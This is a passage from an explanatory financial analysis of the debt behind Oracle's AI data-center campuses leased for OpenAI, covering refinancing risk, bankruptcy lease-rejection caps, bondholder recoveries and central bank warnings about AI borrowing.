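A higher interest rate could make refinancing difficult even if Oracle always paid its rent. Suppose a project company owes $10 billion and has 17 years of rent left to collect. At 7.5% interest, equal payments would come to about $1.05 billion a year. Annual rent of $1.2 billion would cover them 1.14 times, the average ratio KBRA expected in Michigan. At 9.3%, the payments would rise to $1.18 billion, and the same rent would cover them only 1.02 times. To restore the ratio to 1.14, the company could borrow only about $8.9 billion, and its owners would have to provide the other $1.1 billion.

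Some of this cost might fall on Oracle. A person familiar with the New Mexico deal told Reuters that Oracle was responsible for paying the debt costs there, according to CNA's *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data center project over power delays*. If this includes the interest on a new loan, Oracle would pay more when the project company refinanced at a higher rate. If it covers only the costs before the campus opens, the higher interest would reduce the owners' profit.

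Oracle's fundraising could still help the developers indirectly. Selling shares makes Oracle a safer tenant, and if it keeps to its limit on new borrowing, investors will be able to hold more debt that depends on its rent. But the developers' loans come due several years from now, and the terms of new ones will depend on Oracle's credit then, on interest rates and on whether the campuses have power.

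## Who would bear the loss if Oracle or OpenAI stopped paying?

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle's shareholders would take the first loss, because Oracle would still owe the rent. If Oracle went bankrupt, project lenders' losses would depend on whether it kept the lease on the building they financed. If it kept the lease, it would continue paying rent while its own bondholders waited for their money. If it gave up the lease, US law would limit the landlord's claim to two or three years of rent, and the lenders would have to recover most of their money from the building.

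### OpenAI stops paying, but Oracle can still pay

The Michigan project company would still collect about $1.7 billion of rent a year and could pay its bondholders as before. The market price of the bonds would probably fall, but investors who kept them would lose nothing as long as Oracle paid.

Oracle's Michigan leases probably run for about 18 years and OpenAI's agreement for five, so if OpenAI left at the end of its agreement, Oracle would still owe roughly $22 billion in rent. Oracle says in its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) that its power contracts may also outlast its customer contracts. It collects some payments in advance and checks customers' credit, but warns that these precautions cannot remove the risk and that some customers may have a lot of debt.

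Rent would be a fairly small part of Oracle's loss. At the average price in OpenAI's agreement, the campus should bring in about $13 billion a year, nearly eight times the rent. Oracle and its customers may also put about $28 billion of equipment into the buildings, based on the difference between the $44 billion of property in Oracle's tax request and the campus's $16 billion cost.

Oracle could offer the computing power to other customers. If its gross margin on the OpenAI contract is 35%, as in the example it gave investors, it could charge a new customer about a third less than OpenAI before losing its gross profit. Once it had bought the chips, Oracle would have reason to accept even less, because any price above the running costs would help pay the rent.

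Losing OpenAI at all five sites would be much harder to absorb. If the other sites have the same ratio of rent to debt as Michigan, the total rent will be about $10 billion a year. Oracle's operations generated $32 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, but this included $4.6 billion that customers paid well in advance, according to capefearadvisors. About $40 billion of Oracle's own debt is due by May 2031. Its older software support business brings in nearly $20 billion of revenue a year and doesn't depend on OpenAI, so Oracle might survive the loss of its largest AI customer. But it would have little money left for new data centers, and the rating agencies would probably downgrade it.

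### Oracle goes bankrupt and keeps the campus

Investors and rating agencies disagree about how likely Oracle is to default. In early December 2026, insurance against a default cost about 3.85% of the insured debt a year. Traders usually assume that bondholders would lose 60% of their money in a default, in which case that price implies a chance of default of about 6.4% a year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also want a profit. *Oracle Anleihen* reports that Moody's confirmed Oracle's rating of Baa2, two levels above junk, on November 2. Historically, well below 1% of companies with such a rating have defaulted each year.

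A bankrupt company can keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. Under section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, it must either keep each lease of business property or reject it, which means giving up the property and breaking the contract. It has 120 days to decide, and a court can add 90 more. It generally has to pay the rent that comes due in the meantime. To keep a lease, it must also make up any missed rent, promptly compensate the landlord for other losses, and show that it can pay in the future.

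The project company would therefore fare better than Oracle's bondholders. If the bankruptcy lasted two years and Oracle kept the Michigan campus, the project company would receive about $3.4 billion of rent and could pay its own bondholders all their interest. An investor with $100 million of Oracle's 6.55% notes would go without $13.1 million of interest over the same period. The Bankruptcy Code generally bars claims for interest that accrues after the filing date, although several appeals courts have required a company to pay it if it can repay everyone in full, according to Jones Day's *Statutory Cap on Lease Rejection Damage Claims in Bankruptcy* (2026).

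Oracle would probably want to keep a working campus. Once the chips are in place, the main costs are rent and electricity. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the full 974 megawatts would cost about $600 million a year, bringing rent and electricity to $2.3 billion before staff and repairs. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI is due to pay, so the price of computing could fall a long way before Oracle was better off leaving. The decision would be closer if the chips were obsolete and Oracle had to spend billions replacing them.

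Oracle could also demand a lower rent by threatening to leave. The project company could not afford to give up much. A 20% cut would reduce the rent to about $1.36 billion, below the average debt payments of about $1.47 billion. Bondholders might still accept less if they thought a new tenant would pay even lower rent.

There are four Michigan leases, so Oracle might try to keep some buildings and reject the leases on others. A court could refuse to allow this if it decided that the leases formed a single agreement.

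### Oracle goes bankrupt and rejects the lease

A landlord whose tenant rejects a lease can claim damages for the lost rent, but section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code caps the claim. The landlord can claim any rent already overdue, plus rent for the longest of these periods that the law allows:

- one year, if 15% of the remaining lease is shorter than that
- 15% of the remaining lease, if that is between one and three years
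- three years, if 15% of the remaining lease is longer than that

With 15 years left on the Michigan leases, 15% is 2.25 years. If the rent is a level $1.7 billion a year and none is overdue, the cap is

2.25 × $1.7 billion ≈ $3.8 billion.

Courts disagree about how to apply the 15%. Under the "time approach", the landlord can claim the rent due in the first 15% of the remaining lease term. Under the "rent approach", it can claim 15% of all the remaining rent, within the same one-year and three-year limits. Jones Day's *New York District Court* (2024) explains that the two methods produce the same claim when rent is level. If rent rises, the rent approach produces a larger claim because the total includes the higher payments due in later years.

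| Method | Rent stays at $1.7 billion | Rent starts at $1.7 billion and rises 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time approach | $3.8 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Rent approach | $3.8 billion | $4.6 billion |

Recent decisions favor the time approach. Courts have also counted as rent the taxes and insurance that a tenant pays under its lease, according to National Law Review's *Understanding the Statutory Cap on Landlord Claims for Rejected Leases in Bankruptcy* (2025). This could raise the cap in Michigan, where Oracle pays both, but the landlord would have to pay those bills itself if Oracle stopped.

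The cap is far below the project company's debt. When the leases have 15 years left, probably in late 2030, the company would still be paying only interest and would owe the full $14 billion. The capped claim would also be unsecured, so Oracle would pay the same share of it as of its other unsecured debts. The next table assumes unsecured creditors receive 40 cents for each dollar claimed.

| Creditors | Amount owed to them | Claim against Oracle | Payment from Oracle | Payment per dollar owed |
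|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan bondholders, through the project company | $14 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.5 billion | 11 cents |
| Holders of $14 billion of Oracle's own bonds | $14 billion | $14 billion | $5.6 billion | 40 cents |

Oracle's own bondholders can claim their full principal, so they would receive almost four times as much from Oracle as the Michigan bondholders would. But the Michigan bondholders also have a claim on the campus.

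The cap matters only if the landlord's actual loss exceeds it. The rent for the remaining 15 years is worth about $15 billion today at a discount rate of 7.5%. If a new tenant moved in immediately and paid 90% of Oracle's rent, the landlord would lose about $1.5 billion and could claim all of it. The cap would reduce the claim if the new tenant paid less than about 75% of Oracle's rent.

### The guarantee would probably not avoid the cap

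If Oracle's subsidiary, the tenant in Michigan, went bankrupt but Oracle Corporation did not, the parent should still owe the full rent under its guarantee. The size of a landlord's claim on a guarantor depends on whether the guarantor is also bankrupt, according to the law firm Cullen and Dykman's *Escaping Burdensome Real Estate Leases* (2018).

If Oracle Corporation went bankrupt, most courts would apply the cap to the guarantee as well. The department store company Century 21, for example, had guaranteed the lease of an affiliate that did not file for bankruptcy. The landlord claimed about $44 million on the guarantee, but in 2024 a federal court in New York agreed that the cap applied.

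An earlier case, *In Re Ace Electrical Acquisition, LLC*, is even closer to the Michigan structure. A trustee acting for bondholders made a claim against a bankrupt company that had guaranteed a lease, and the court applied the same limit as it would to a landlord's claim. The Michigan bondholders therefore could not count on a larger claim just because they were trying to collect instead of the building's owners.

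One exception is a 2011 ruling by a bankruptcy judge in the Western District of Texas, who refused to cap a landlord's claim against two guarantors. Oracle is based in that district, in Austin, but the ruling does not bind other judges, and Oracle could probably file elsewhere, for example in Delaware, where it is incorporated.

The cap can apply even if the bankrupt company has enough money to pay the landlord in full. In November 2025 a Missouri court approved a plan for the former 23andMe, a genetic testing company, that capped a landlord's $9.7 million claim but still allowed for a possible payment to shareholders. Bondholders in Michigan could therefore lose money while Oracle's shareholders kept some of theirs, although Oracle's debts would probably leave little for shareholders.

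Congress wanted to stop landlords with long leases from taking most of the money available to other creditors. Courts, including the appeals court in *Cutler v. Lindsey*, also point out that a landlord can reduce its loss by finding another tenant. That reasoning applies better to a shop or office than to a gigawatt campus, which few companies could use.

Oracle's own lenders would benefit from the cap on landlords' claims. Suppose Oracle rejected all the leases that had not begun by August 2026, which carry $288 billion of rent, and the landlords found no new tenants. Capped at 15% of that rent, the landlords' claims would be about $43 billion. Without the cap, they would be about $170 billion after discounting. If Oracle had $50 billion to share among these landlords and the lenders behind its $135 billion of borrowings, each creditor would receive about 28 cents per dollar claimed with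 the cap and 16 cents without it.

Lenders might have a better claim if Oracle guarantees a landlord's loan directly, because the cap applies to damages for ending a lease. Oracle guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of one landlord's debt in this way. Lenders could ask for similar guarantees on future projects, but Oracle would then take on much of the risk it meant to avoid by leasing.

### What is the campus worth without Oracle?

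The Michigan bondholders have a claim on the land, the buildings, and the power and cooling systems, but generally not on the chips, which belong to Oracle or its customers. A new tenant would have to buy the existing equipment or bring its own, at a cost that could exceed the value of the campus.

The electricity contracts are with Oracle too. If Oracle rejected them along with the leases, a new tenant would need its own agreement with DTE Energy. The transmission lines and substation would still be there, which should make an agreement easier to reach. But an empty data center with no right to a gigawatt of power would be worth much less than one with a secure supply.

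Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon are the most obvious candidates to rent such a large site. They could afford the equipment, and their credit is stronger than Oracle's. If Oracle failed while OpenAI was still growing, OpenAI could also lease the campus directly, since it would already have work running there. Bondholders would then depend on OpenAI's credit without Oracle's guarantee.

Scarce power is the main reason to expect that a developer could find a new tenant quickly. Oracle says in its annual report that power for data centers is in short supply around the world, and a developer can wait years for a new grid connection. When Oracle did not take the Abilene expansion, Crusoe soon leased it to Microsoft. GlobalCapital reports in *CMBS data center rent rolls should have standardized disclosures* that many investors expect another company to replace a departing data center tenant quickly.

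The same article warns that this could change if AI companies need fewer data centers. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose cheaper methods made investors question how much computing the industry would need. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes several large tenants that ended or withdrew from leases in 2025, leaving developers with empty buildings and lenders with more risk. Strong overall demand for data centers therefore does not guarantee a new tenant for every site.

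The next table shows estimates of what the Michigan bondholders would recover at different rents. The estimates are based on the assumptions that the campus stands empty for a year before a new tenant signs a 15-year lease, that buyers value the rent at a discount rate of 9%, and that Oracle's unsecured creditors receive 40 cents on the dollar. They exclude the cost of maintaining the empty campus and any value after the new lease ends.

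| New rent compared with Oracle's | Value of the campus | Payment from Oracle | Bondholders' recovery per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $9.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 78 cents |
| 50% | $6.3 billion | $1.5 billion | 56 cents |
| 25% | $3.1 billion | $1.5 billion | 33 cents |

On these assumptions, the Michigan bondholders would do better than Oracle's own bondholders if a new tenant paid more than about a third of Oracle's rent. If Oracle's creditors recovered 60 cents on the dollar instead, the new tenant would have to pay about half. An investor who believes that power will stay scarce therefore has a reason to prefer the Michigan bonds, despite the cap on the landlord's claim.

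The owners would lose money before the bondholders did. Related Digital and Blackstone's funds would probably lose all $2 billion of their equity in all three examples, because the campus and the claim on Oracle would be worth less than the debt. They might put in more money to pay interest for a year if they expected a new tenant to pay close to the old rent. If they expected only half the old rent, they would have little reason to do so, and the bondholders could take over the campus or sell it.

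Lenders to an unfinished site could fare worse. If Oracle failed during construction, they would have to either spend more money to finish the building or sell it incomplete. In New Mexico, the building would also need power before most tenants could use it. Blue Owl's $3 billion of equity would absorb the first losses there, and the banks and other lenders would bear the rest.

### Construction loans can fail even if Oracle pays

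The project companies for the two Vantage sites and New Mexico still have to refinance $56 billion of construction loans. Clifford Chance says developers typically do this with a rated bond once a data center is open and earning rent. The project companies will therefore need Oracle to have good credit when they refinance, as well as to pay its rent on time.

A default by OpenAI could therefore hurt the banks even if Oracle paid its rent in full. If rating agencies cut Oracle's credit rating to junk, the new bonds would probably be junk too. Companies sold $26.6 billion of junk bonds for US AI infrastructure in the first four months of 2026, less than half of the debt on these three sites that needs refinancing.

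A project company that owes $10 billion and receives $1.2 billion a year in rent could borrow about $8.9 billion at an interest rate of 9.3%, but only about $7.9 billion at 11%. At the higher rate, the owners would have to find the other $2.1 billion of the debt. If they had originally paid for an eighth of the project, as in Michigan, they would have invested only about $1.4 billion, and they might prefer to hand the site to the lenders.

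The lenders would not necessarily lose money. Oracle's rent could repay the loan over 17 years at its original interest rate of about 6.5%, with the rent covering payments of about $990 million a year. The lenders would have to wait much longer than planned, and Oracle's lease would have to remain in force after they took over the building. Clifford Chance advises lenders to secure this in a separate agreement with the tenant.

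The debt market had already become more selective by November 2026. Moody's warned that weaker borrowers might struggle to refinance loans due between 2027 and 2029, and companies shelved some planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The loans for Oracle's sites would fall due in late 2029 without extensions, or after 2029 if both extensions were used.

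The Michigan bonds don't carry this refinancing risk, but their holders are exposed to Oracle for much longer. If Oracle failed in 2035, a bank repaid in 2030 would be safe, but investors in the Michigan bonds would still be owed most of their principal.

### Who holds the debt?

PIMCO's funds and client accounts hold the largest known share of the Michigan bonds, about $10 billion. The people and institutions whose money PIMCO manages would bear most of the losses on that share, rather than PIMCO itself. If bondholders recovered 56 cents on the dollar, those clients would lose about $4.4 billion of principal. The buyers of the other $4 billion of bonds have not been publicly identified.

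Banks such as JPMorgan, MUFG and SMBC arranged the construction loans, but how much each still holds is mostly private. A bank's shareholders bear its losses first, unless the bank has passed part of the risk to outside investors. Policyholders of insurers and investors in private credit funds could also lose money, though it is unclear how much of the debt those firms bought.

### What central banks said in 2026

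Central banks worried more about AI borrowing as a whole than about any one tenant. In November, the US Federal Reserve said that debt, guarantees and not-yet-started leases for AI infrastructure could exceed $3 trillion (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). It said that the links between technology companies, lenders and special-purpose vehicles "necessitate close monitoring". In its survey, 20 of 23 market contacts named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from half of those surveyed in the spring.

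The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, their financing vehicles and utilities, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). The construction loans for Oracle's sites total about $66 billion, and foreign banks and other lenders hold part of that, so losses on these sites alone would be small compared with the US banks' total exposure. The greater danger is that many AI borrowers struggle to repay their debts at the same time.

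According to the Federal Reserve, a strong technology company that signs leases or guarantees can absorb losses that would otherwise spread to lenders, but its own exposure may be much larger than its balance sheet suggests. Oracle could probably absorb the loss of one customer at one campus. Its promises are less reliable protection against a general fall in AI spending, because that could threaten Oracle itself. If Oracle went bankrupt, the bankruptcy cap would reduce what its landlords could claim.

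The Bank of England also warned on November 26 that "stress at individual firms can affect financing conditions for similar projects", according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). In September, Oracle's notice in New Mexico had already disrupted financing talks for other sites. The Bank added that off-balance-sheet commitments make it harder to judge whether companies can pay what they may owe, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

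Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Deputy Governor Katharine Braddick called the risk of investors turning against AI "a very live part of our supervision". On the same day, the Bank set out plans to lower capital requirements for some British lenders, but the change was aimed at banks that focus on the domestic market, which are less likely than international banks to hold loans for American data centers.
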